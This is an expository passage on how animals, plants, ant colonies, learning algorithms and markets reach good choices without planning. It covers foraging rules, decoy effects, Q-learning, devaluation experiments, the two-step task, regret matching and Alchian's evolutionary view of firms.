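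These large losses depend on what Nonacs assumed about predators. When the danger in a patch stayed constant, animals that followed the theorem did 78 per cent as well at surviving, and when travel was safe too, they did 98 per cent as well. Many of the animals in his survey also lived in laboratories without predators, so his explanation requires them to have stayed cautious even there. A result from blue jays supports him. They stayed too long in empty patches, and even longer if they had eaten beforehand. A full bird has less reason than a hungry one to risk a journey, but if the birds merely underrated the other patches, a meal should not affect how long they stay. Still, anyone can explain a long stay by adding enough danger to the model afterwards, so a fair test would measure the danger first.

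### Rules for leaving

The theorem does not explain how an animal could know the average yield of a habitat it has only partly seen. *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within-patch experience* (Latty and Beekman, 2015) lists simpler rules that biologists have proposed. A forager might leave after a fixed time, after a fixed number of food items, or after a certain time without finding anything. In 1979, the biologist Jeff Waage suggested that wasps that lay their eggs in other insects become more or less likely to leave with each victim they find.

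Latty and Beekman looked for such rules in slime moulds, which have no brain. The best-studied species, *Physarum polycephalum*, spends most of its life as a single giant cell with many nuclei, which creeps over the forest floor and engulfs its food. The researchers laid out nine discs of oatmeal jelly, some with 6 per cent oatmeal and some with 1, and put plastic under each so that the cell could not detect the food through the surface of the dish. Each rich disc that *Physarum* engulfed cut its chance of leaving the patch, per unit of time, to about 40 per cent of what it had been. It was also more than three times as likely to leave a lit patch as a dark one, which makes sense because light damages it.

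The cell needs no memory to follow this rule. After eating rich food, *Physarum* moves more slowly and searches a smaller area, and this alone keeps it in the patch longer. Latty and Beekman could not rule out a slightly different rule based on the time since the last meal, because a slime mould can touch several pieces of food at once and its meals have no clear end.

Whether a rule of this kind works depends on how food is distributed. If patches differ a lot, finding food is a sign of a rich patch, so the forager should stay. If every patch held five items, each find would leave less to eat, so the forager should become more willing to leave. The second slime mould in the study, *Didymium bahiense*, stayed longer after finding any food, rich or poor, although it strongly preferred rich food when offered both. Its rule may suit a different natural diet, but biologists know too little about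 how it feeds in the wild to tell.

### Ducks and bread

When many animals feed together, the best patch for each one depends on where the others go. *Competitive Foraging in Mallards* (Harper, 1982) describes a study of this in a flock of 33 wild ducks on a lake in Cambridge in the winter of 1979–80. Two people stood 20 metres apart and threw pieces of bread at regular intervals.

In some trials, one person threw 48 grams of bread a minute and the other 24. If 22 ducks go to the first and 11 to the second, ducks at either site get about 2.2 grams a minute on average. A duck that then switches sites gets less, because it makes its new site more crowded, so this split is a Nash equilibrium. Ecologists call it the ideal free distribution. It is "ideal" because the animals judge the sites correctly, and "free" because none can keep another out.

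The flock reached this split within about 80 seconds. After that, the average number of ducks at the poorer site did not differ significantly from 11, although single trials settled at between 8 and 13. When both people threw equally fast, the expected number at each site was 16.5, and the average was again close to this after 80 seconds. Single trials varied more widely, from 10 to 23.

Very few ducks had eaten anything by that time, so they could not have been comparing meals. Harper suspected that they watched how often bread hit the water. To test this, he had both people throw at the same rate, but one threw pieces twice as heavy. The flock first split about evenly, as if the sites were equally good. After about four and a half minutes, ducks began to leave the site with the small pieces, and within 380 seconds of the start about 11 remained there. By then the ducks had been there long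 enough to try the bread at both sites.

Harper proposed a rule that each duck could follow on its own, choosing each site with a probability equal to that site's share of the food. With 33 ducks and one-third of the food at the poorer site, this rule puts between 8 and 14 ducks there in about four trials out of five. The real flocks fitted this pattern in November and January, but clustered more tightly around 11 than the rule predicts, so the ducks may have corrected some of their first choices. A lone duck would do badly with this rule, as people do when they match their guesses to the frequency of Xs and Os. Matching works in a flock because every extra duck makes a site less attractive.

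Individual ducks got very unequal shares of the bread, despite the even split between sites. In trials with only one feeding site, six dominant birds took 59 per cent of the bread, when equal shares would have given them 18 per cent. In December, four of these six usually fed together, mostly at the richer site. When they were there, an average of 14 ducks went to the poorer site, compared with 9 when the four were at the poorer site themselves. The other ducks seem to have avoided them, which was sensible but made the numbers at each site differ from those predicted.

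Later tests found roughly the same pattern, but experiments on fish and ducks have generally found too few animals at the better site. In experiments by Russell Gray and Martyn Kennedy in the 1990s, described on a University of Waikato blog, one person fed mallards six times as fast as another. More ducks went to the faster thrower, but their numbers did not exactly match the feeding rates, perhaps because the ducks could not judge the rates accurately or because they squabbled.

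### Peas and variable pots

Some choices are between a steady supply and a variable one. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* illustrates this with a stranded traveller who needs $900 to get home. She can have $800 for certain, or toss a coin for $1,000 or nothing. The $800 is worth more on average but won't get her home, so she should toss the coin. If the fare were $700, she should take the $800. By the same reasoning, risk sensitivity theory predicts that organisms should gamble when the steady option is too poor to live on and avoid gambling when it is good enough.

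Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh tested this prediction in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016). They grew each pea plant with its roots divided between two pots. In a preliminary experiment, the plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. The researchers then gave both pots the same average nutrient concentration, but held the concentration constant in one and varied it in the other. After three months, they weighed the roots in each pot (Taylor, *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*). The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher.

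The plants therefore switched in the direction the theory predicts, which animals often fail to do. But Dener and colleagues warn that the plants may not be responding to variability itself. Root growth does not rise in a straight line with nitrogen, either in a single root or in the whole plant, and this alone could produce some of the effect. Suppose that doubling nutrients quadruples root growth when nutrients are scarce. If roots in a pot held at 1 unit grow by 1 unit, roots in a pot that alternates between 0 and 2 units grow by 0 and 4, an average of 2. When nutrients are plentiful, growth levels off, so good spells add less growth than bad spells take away, and the constant pot ends up with more roots.

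On this account, the plant grows roots according to the current level of nitrogen in the soil and would need no way of sensing variability. The growth curve could still be an adaptation, but it might have evolved for reasons unrelated to risk. The traveller's reasoning would then describe the curve's result without explaining why the curve exists. To test whether plants respond to variability itself, an experiment would have to measure the growth curve with constant nutrients, then check whether plants in pots with variable nutrients grow more or fewer roots than the curve predicts.

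### Networks without a planner

*Physarum* can find a short route through a maze. It first spreads out in all directions as a network of tubes, through which it pumps fluid back and forth. The review *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes how it then withdraws from areas without food and widens the tubes that carry nutrients. Suppose two equally wide tubes join the same two pieces of food, and one tube is twice as long as the other. The longer tube resists the flow twice as much, so it carries half as much fluid. The shorter tube widens, which lowers its resistance and draws in more of the flow, while the longer one narrows. Each piece of tube responds only to the fluid passing through it, but together the pieces select the shorter route.

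A Japanese group placed food around the cell in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo, and the cell grew a network much like the real railway system. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, cite this as evidence that the cell's networks are about as efficient as those of human engineers. Their own experiment used the two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces two machines with unknown odds and has to learn which one pays better without wasting too many coins on the worse one.

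Reid and colleagues placed each cell between two strips of small jelly blocks, some containing oats. In one version, one strip had four food blocks out of 31 and the other had eight. The cells explored about seven blocks on each strip before concentrating on one, and most of them chose the better strip. When the food blocks were in random positions, the cells explored about eleven blocks, and most still chose the better strip, even though the worse one often had more food near the start. No cell took the test twice, so the researchers attribute the strategy to evolution rather than practice.

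The researchers then compared ten possible rules with the cells' movements. The best-fitting rule was to extend in each direction with a probability equal to that direction's share of the food found so far. The count for each side starts at one, so that both directions have a chance from the start. A cell that has found three food blocks on the right and one on the left will next move right with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. Finding food makes further movement in that direction more likely, so the cell gradually shifts from exploring to committing to one side. The rule comes fairly close to the best possible strategy, which takes far more calculation. It also fitted the movements much better than a rule of growing towards food detected nearby, so past finds clearly mattered. The comparison could rank only the ten rules that the researchers had thought of.

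*Physarum* can also combine foods. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which researchers offered it eleven foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate, none of which had the ratio it does best on. The cell spread over several of them and took in a mixture close to that ratio.

### A decoy for a slime mould

The same organism fails a standard test of consistency. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) found that adding a worse option changed its preferences, although those preferences were not circular. They offered it two foods, each with a drawback: one contained 3 per cent oatmeal and lay in the dark, and the other contained 5 per cent but lay under bright light. The cells chose each about equally often, as Yong reports in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. When the researchers added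 a third food, with 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, few cells chose it, but about 80 per cent now chose the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent the 5 per cent food.

The third food is a decoy. It is clearly worse than the 3 per cent food, since both are in the dark, but harder to compare with the brightly lit one. Such decoys also influence people, honeybees, starlings and hummingbirds. The change from even odds to four to one breaks the constant-ratio rule, although, as the ruffs show, breaking it need not reduce fitness.

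The likely cause is how the cell reacts to food. Each part contracts rhythmically, faster when it touches food and more slowly in bright light, and adjusts its rhythm to its neighbours. Fluid flows towards the parts that contract fastest, so how strongly the cell moves towards one food depends on what its other parts are touching. This lets the cell compare foods easily, but it gives no food a fixed value, so a decoy can change its choice.

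### Ants choosing a nest

A colony of 50 to 200 *Temnothorax* ants can live inside a nutshell. When their nest breaks, the ants have to agree on a new one. No ant directs the search, and most of the ants that take part visit only one of the possible sites, but the colony can still choose the better site.

Scouts leave the old nest and search separately. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it, then goes home and leads one other ant there. It waits longer before doing so if the site is poor. The follower inspects the site itself and, if it is good enough, goes back to fetch another ant. Good sites therefore gain visitors faster than poor ones. When a scout meets enough other ants at a site, a number called the quorum, it stops leading followers one at a time and starts carrying nestmates there, which is quicker. Once one site reaches the quorum, the rest of the colony usually moves in before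 any other site can catch up.

Suppose the number of ants at site A doubles every 10 minutes, and the number at site B, which is worse, doubles every 15. If one scout finds each site at the same moment, A has 16 ants after 40 minutes and B has about 6. If the quorum is 16, the colony moves to A. It has compared the sites by how fast their numbers of ants grew, even if no ant has seen both. The replicator equation describes this growth, with recruitment in place of reproduction.

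The size of the quorum matters because scouts do not find all sites at once. Suppose a scout finds B 15 minutes before another finds A. B reaches 4 ants 15 minutes after A is found, and A reaches 4 ants 5 minutes later, so a colony with a quorum of 4 would pick B, the worse site. But A reaches 16 ants 40 minutes after it is found, 5 minutes before B does, so a colony with a quorum of 16 would pick A. A larger quorum makes the colony more likely to pick the better site even when scouts find it later, but leaves the colony without a home for longer.

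If animals are susceptible to decoys because they compare options, then a colony in which few ants compare options should be immune. Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested this in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*. They gave 26 colonies a choice between two nests, which the colonies picked about equally often, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. They then added decoys designed to make one nest or the other look better, but the colonies' preferences did not shift.

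That result left open whether ants are susceptible to decoys at all. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) settled this in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* by giving the same choice to whole colonies and to ants on their own. The lone ants' preference between the two nests depended on which decoy they had seen, but the colonies' preference did not. A lone ant has to visit several sites itself, so it can compare them. In a colony, other ants visit the decoy, find it poor and bring few followers to it, and the ants at the good sites never see it.

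Colonies also divide their time better than single ants. When two options are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm, so a rational chooser should decide quickly. People tend to take longer instead. In *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, single ants made the same mistake, taking longer to move when the nests were similar, but whole colonies did not.

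Groups do not always choose better than individuals, however. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that colonies were better than single ants at telling apart two nests of similar quality, but worse when the difference was large. Recruitment amplifies small differences that a single ant would miss. When the difference is obvious, an ant that has visited both nests can pick the better one, while a colony may already have gathered at the worse nest because a scout found it first. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, treats this as a case of a wise crowd becoming foolish.

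In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) regard positive feedback, in which each visitor to an option attracts more visitors, as central to such decisions. They point out that ant colonies escape the decoy effect in some situations, while slime moulds, which also use positive feedback, do not. Dividing a decision among many parts is therefore not enough to make it consistent. The difference may lie in what the parts can sense. The parts of a slime mould are joined and continually adjust to one another, so a decoy at one end can affect the response at the other. Ants that have visited different nests influence one another mainly by recruiting, and a nest that attracts few recruits has little influence on the rest of the colony.

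## How can trial and error reach good choices without planning?

A single animal can improve during its own life by repeating what has worked, whereas an ant colony's choice of nest depends on many ants and a species adapts over many generations. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a pedal. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything until it hit the latch by accident. It got out faster over repeated trials, but the improvement was gradual. If it had suddenly understood the latch, it should have escaped quickly from then on.

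Thorndike proposed that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and the animal's action in it, while discomfort weakens it. He later named this the law of effect. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, put it more simply, saying that an action becomes more likely when reinforcement follows it. As in natural selection, actions vary at first and the successful ones become common, so a cat can learn to open a latch without understanding how it works.

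Late rewards are harder to learn from. A rat may take five turns in a maze before it finds food. Only the last turn comes just before the food, but the rat needed the other four to get there.

### Storing the value of a move

Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, passes credit back one step at a time. The learner keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After every move the learner notes the reward r and the new situation s′, and changes one entry:

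Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the table's highest number for any action a′ in the new situation s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The square bracket contains the prediction error, the difference between the new estimate and the old one.

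Suppose a corridor runs from A to B to a goal, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and start every entry at 0. On the first trip, moving from A to B changes nothing, because B's entry is still 0. Moving from B to the goal raises B's entry to 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. On the second trip, B's entry is already 0.5, so moving from A to B raises A's entry to 0.5 · (0.9 · 0.5) = 0.225.

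| Trip | Value of moving on from A | Value of moving on from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

The entries tend to 0.9 and 1. If the learner can also stand still, the entry for doing so at A tends to 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, because standing still delays the reward by one step. Moving on has the higher entry, so a learner that always picks the action with the highest entry walks straight to the goal.

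Q-learning is called model-free because it doesn't predict what follows a move. Nothing in the table records that A leads to B, and the learner looks up B's value only after arriving there. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) point out in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that such learning takes little computation and allows quick choices, but wastes information. In a corridor of 20 steps, the reward would not change the table's entry for the first step until the twentieth trip. A learner with a map could work out the value of every step as soon as it found the goal.

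### When the stored values come out right

In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the numbers converge with probability 1 to the values of acting optimally if certain conditions hold. There must be finitely many situations and actions, rewards must be bounded, and γ must be below 1. The chances of each reward and each next situation must depend only on the present situation and action, and stay the same over time. The learner must try every action in every situation infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do if α is 1/n at the entry's nth update. Once the numbers are right, choosing the action with the highest number in each situation is the best policy.

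The constant rate of 0.5 breaks the condition on learning rates. This does no harm in the corridor, where nothing is random. But if the goal gave a reward only half the time, B's entry would never settle, because the latest trip would always make up half of the estimate.

People and animals often stop trying things too soon. A diner who has a bad meal on her first visit to a good restaurant may never go back and find out that she was unlucky. Bhui and colleagues list this "hot stove effect" among the ways learning goes wrong. They contrast "kind" environments, where feedback is prompt, complete and clear, with "wicked" ones, where it is late, partial or misleading. A manager who hires by interview, for example, sees how her recruits turn out but learns nothing about the people she rejected.

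A table is also impractical when there are too many situations to visit. Programs that learn video games from the screen replace the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for situations that did not come up in training. The 1992 proof does not cover such networks. Researchers have also found signs of planning inside some networks that learned from reward alone, so knowing the training method is not enough to tell how a finished network chooses.

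### Spoiling the reward

A rat may press a lever because pressing has been rewarded before, or because it expects food and wants it. To separate these explanations, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. After this training, they gave the experimental group an aversion to the lever food and the control group an aversion to the free food. The aversion came from letting the rats eat sucrose pellets and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

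In the final test, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had acquired aversions, which later tests confirmed were about equally strong. Withholding the food also mattered, because if pressing had delivered the unpleasant pellets, the rats could have learned to stop by the law of effect.

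A Q-learner would have kept pressing the lever, because its stored value for the lever would date from before the illness and only further presses could change it. The rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. Devaluation therefore tests for a simple world model.

With more practice, rats can lose this ability to adjust. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that rats respond to a change in the food's value after limited training but not after extended training. Psychologists call the inflexible behaviour a habit. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, did not adjust even after limited training, which suggests that planning depends on brain tissue that habits do not require.

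But long practice does not always produce a habit. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed. These rats still adjusted after overtraining, and seemed to get better at it. The timing of rewards may also matter. In one experiment in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, a press earned food only after a delay that varied at random. Rats adjusted when the delay averaged 90 seconds, but not when it averaged 15. Rats with the shorter delay also got more of the food during training, so the reward rate alone may not explain the difference.

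Even a rat that plans may need experience to learn what a result is worth. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. After a single illness, the rats immediately performed the second action less. They cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions further from the reward depend on its value as the animal has experienced it.

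### The trouble with human habits

Psychologists have struggled to produce the same change from planning to habit in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six training trials and another had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. If practice had formed a habit, the group with more training should have kept pressing the useless pedal more often than the other group, but it did not. Two of the other attempts repeated a 2009 study, the only one that had found an effect of extra training in people. In that study, people who trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, while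 people who trained for one day cut back.

Two other teams also failed to repeat the 2009 result. In both studies, though, many people kept responding for the snack whether they had trained for one day or three. The teams took this to mean that one day is enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced food with money and made a response that had earned money lose it. Among 107 participants, extra training again made no difference, and most people adjusted. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier teams' data, too, people whose desire for the food fell less after eating it were more likely to keep responding.

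Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used another method, in which responding started to prevent the reward, and also found no habit after three days of overtraining. However, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but adjusted when they had more time. Practice may still build habits that people can override, and an unhurried test would miss them.

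### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues designed a task in which each choice gives some evidence of whether a person is planning. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round they first chose between two Tibetan characters, each with its own coloured screen. A character led to its own screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other character's screen 30 per cent of the time. On that screen they chose between two more options, which might earn them money. The chances of winning drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so there was always something to learn.

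The informative rounds are those in which a character leads to the unusual screen and the player then wins. Suppose the left character usually leads to pink and the right one to blue, and a player who chose left lands on blue and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left came before the reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose right. If she valued both screens at 0.5 and now values blue at 0.6, then

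left is worth 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.53
right is worth 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.57

People's choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was weaker after an unusual transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based, though the weights varied widely between people.

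The players did the task in a brain scanner. Researchers had previously linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to model-free prediction errors. In this task, the activity also reflected predictions based on planning, and more strongly in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train the model-free system, which would then store the choices that planning favored and repeat them without further thought. If so, some habits come from earlier deliberation.

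### Habits that look like plans

Planning is nearly useless in the original two-step task. Akam and colleagues simulated the task and tuned each strategy to win as often as possible. The planner won 55.7 per cent of rounds and the simple model-free learner won 55.8 per cent, while random choices win 50 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found by simulation that planning brings no gain in this task, so the effort of planning is wasted.

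Akam and colleagues then studied a simplified version in which planning helps more. Each character leads to its usual screen 80 per cent of the time, and there is no second choice. The chance of winning is 80 per cent on one screen and 20 per cent on the other, and these odds swap after a block of rounds. The planner won 64.9 per cent of rounds and the simple learner 59.4 per cent. A fixed habit with only four rules can also do well. It consists of choosing left after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and right after a win on blue or a loss on pink. Within a block, this habit leads to the better character 80 per cent of the time and wins about 61 per cent of rounds.

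A player can learn the four rules by trial and error, treating the last result as a cue, like a coloured light. If she then lands on blue by the unusual route and wins, she will choose right, just as a planner would, but without considering where a character leads. The one difference is that her choices depend only on the last round, while a planner's also reflect earlier ones.

An agent with a slightly better habit is even harder to distinguish from a planner. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is the good one and always makes the same choice for a given estimate. In the simulations, it won about as often as the planner, and the usual analysis did not distinguish the two. Akam and colleagues could do so only by fitting a full model of each strategy to the choices.

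The simplified task can even make the basic learner look like a planner. A learner with a strong preference is usually right, and being right makes some results more common, such as a win on the usual screen. The learner then repeats its choice because of the preference it already had, but in the analysis the repetition looks like a response to the result. Controlling for whether the choice was correct removes this problem.

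Later researchers changed the task to exclude such habits. In the version used in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the screens that each choice usually leads to occasionally swap, so "win on pink, choose left" stops being reliable. A planner can cope by updating its model. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, which describes the same task, raises the reverse possibility, that apparently model-free choices come from planned sequences of actions. Someone who plans "left, then left" as a unit may repeat the whole sequence after a win, whichever screen appeared in between.

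Results also vary between studies. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* again found a mixture of both strategies. But in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, patients with brain damage and healthy volunteers all did better than chance on a variant of the task with no sign of model-based planning.

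### Learning from regret

Q-learning's guarantee depends on the odds staying fixed, but they change when the opponent is also learning. In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose all three actions with equal probability. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) explains that Q-learning can settle only on a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. Any single action in this game loses to another, so two Q-learners cannot both settle.

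In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described regret matching, in which players choose actions based on regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned so far by playing it in every round, if her opponent's moves had stayed the same. In the simplest form of regret matching, she plays each action with probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative.

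Suppose she plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round she plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Say she plays scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have earned 1 more than she got and paper 2 more, so the totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. She next plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/3.

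She makes no forecast of her opponent's next move, but in the long run she does almost as well as the best single action would have done. To see why, let R(a) be the regret for action a, with negative values set to zero, and let p(a) be R(a) divided by the sum of all the R's. If action a would earn u(a) in the next round, its regret changes on average by

u(a) − Σ p(b) · u(b)

If we multiply this change by R(a) and add up the results for all the actions, the total is zero. The sum of the squared regrets therefore grows on average by at most the sum of the squared changes. In rock-paper-scissors, the squared changes add up to at most 0² + 1² + 2² = 5 per round. After T rounds, the expected sum of the squared regrets is at most 5T, so the expected regret for any action is at most √(5T), or √(5/T) per round. After 10,000 rounds, this per-round bound is about 0.02, however the opponent plays,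 provided he cannot see her move in advance.

### Correlated equilibrium

A player can have no regret of this kind and still miss an obvious improvement. Suppose two players always make the same move, playing rock together a third of the time, paper a third and scissors a third, so every round is a draw. Neither would have done better by playing one action throughout, since that would also earn 0 on average. But either could have won a third of the rounds by playing paper whenever she was about to play rock.

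Hart and Mas-Colell proved their main theorem for a version of regret matching in which the player looks back only at the rounds where she made the same move as in the latest one. For each alternative move, she works out how much she would have gained by playing it instead in all those rounds, and divides the gain by the total number of rounds so far. She switches to each better move with a probability proportional to the result, and otherwise repeats her latest move. After losing with rock, for example, she might play paper with probability 1/6, scissors with probability 1/3 and rock again with probability 1/2.

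If all players do this, then with probability 1 the frequencies with which each combination of moves has occurred approach the set of correlated equilibria. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974. Imagine that a referee draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player only her own part. The referee's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by disobeying while the others obey. Write ψ(s) for the probability of combination s, uᵢ for player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ for the other players' moves. Then for every player i and every pair of moves j and k,

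Σ ψ(s) · [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0

where the sum runs over the combinations in which player i's part is j.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are better for everyone than the symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the hawk-dove game, a referee could toss a coin to decide which animal plays hawk and which plays dove. The animal assigned hawk earns 2 and would earn 1 if it switched to dove. The animal assigned dove earns 0 and would earn −1 if it switched to hawk. Both therefore do best to obey, and each earns 1 on average, compared with 0.5 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where half the population are hawks. Regret matching needs no referee, because the players' shared history can coordinate their moves.

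The theorem describes frequencies over a long history. Play need not settle down, the frequencies may keep moving within the set, and the players need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player must also know what her other moves would have earned. In rock-paper-scissors she can work this out from her opponent's hand, but often the result of an untried action stays unknown. Hart and Mas-Colell published a variant of the procedure in 2001 that needs only the player's own past moves and payoffs.

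### From regret to poker

Poker is harder because a player makes several decisions in each hand without seeing her opponent's cards. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues adapted regret matching to such games with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and keeps separate regrets for each combination of a player's own cards and the betting so far. It gives more weight to regrets in situations that the cards and the opponent's choices make more likely.

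In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain more than 2ε per hand by changing strategy alone. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues applied a refined version of the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of the bets. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand against the resulting strategy. Libratus, a program that beat four leading professionals at the no-limit game in 2017, used the same kind of method to prepare an overall strategy and worked out finer details during play.

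These programs use the rules of the game to calculate what other bets would have earned, so they are not model-free. But they can learn to bluff without anyone programming them to, and without a theory of the opponent's psychology. If betting with a weak hand would have earned more in past play, the regret value for that bet rises and the program makes it more often.

### When the better reward leads to a worse total

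In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons with two keys to peck divide their pecks roughly in proportion to the food each key has delivered. He and William Vaughan later explained this by melioration, in which an animal shifts its time towards whichever option currently gives the higher return. The shifting stops when the returns are equal or the animal spends all its time on one option. Melioration can lead to very poor choices when choices affect later rewards, even though it seems a sensible use of the law of effect.

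Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between A and B, and x is the share of her last ten choices that were A. Choosing A yields 6 − 4x, and choosing B yields 4 − 4x.

| Share of A | A pays | B pays | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A always pays 2 more than B, so someone who follows the higher return moves towards A until she chooses nothing else. She then earns 2 each time, but would earn 4 each time if she always chose B. This is because each choice of A brings an extra 2 immediately but lowers each of the next ten payments by 0.4, a total loss of 4.

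Herrnstein and the economist Drazen Prelec applied this reasoning to addiction. Heavy use of a drug can make both the drug and everything else less enjoyable, while the drug remains the better option at each moment. Vaughan had already tested melioration on pigeons in 1981, using food schedules on which the division of time it predicted would not earn the most food. The pigeons divided their time as melioration predicted and got less food than they could have.

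Q-learning can make the same mistake. If its table treats every choice between A and B as the same situation, it leaves out past choices that affect the payoffs, which breaks a condition of the convergence proof. A learner whose table distinguishes every sequence of the last ten choices can do better. With a discount of 0.9, the payments it would lose by choosing A are worth about 2.3 at the moment of choice, more than the 2 it would gain, so it can learn to choose B. But it has to try both options many times after each of the 1,024 sequences.

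## How can markets and cultures solve problems their members do not understand?

In a market or a culture, many people can each try a different option, whereas someone who learns by trial and error has to try the options herself. The options that work can then spread even if nobody knows why they work. The economist Armen Alchian applied this idea to business in 1950.

### Firms that happen to make a profit

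Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the textbook assumption of the time that firms maximise profit, because this is no guide to action when the future is uncertain. Each decision could lead to a range of profits and losses, and these ranges overlap, so a firm cannot know which decision will bring the most profit. But firms that make losses disappear, leaving the profitable ones in business, whatever reasoning their owners used.

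Alchian imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although none of the travellers could. The drivers who are still moving were only lucky, though they may look far-sighted. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver changes route, because the drivers stranded there can set off again.

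The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose one kind of firm needs ten workers and €100 of machinery to make a batch of goods, while another needs six workers and €150 of machinery. The first kind has lower costs at a wage of €10 (€200 against €210), but the second does at a wage of €15 (€240 against €250). Even if every manager truthfully told a survey that wages have no effect on how many workers he employs, a rise from €10 to €15 would lead the industry to use fewer workers and more machinery, as the second kind of firm took over.

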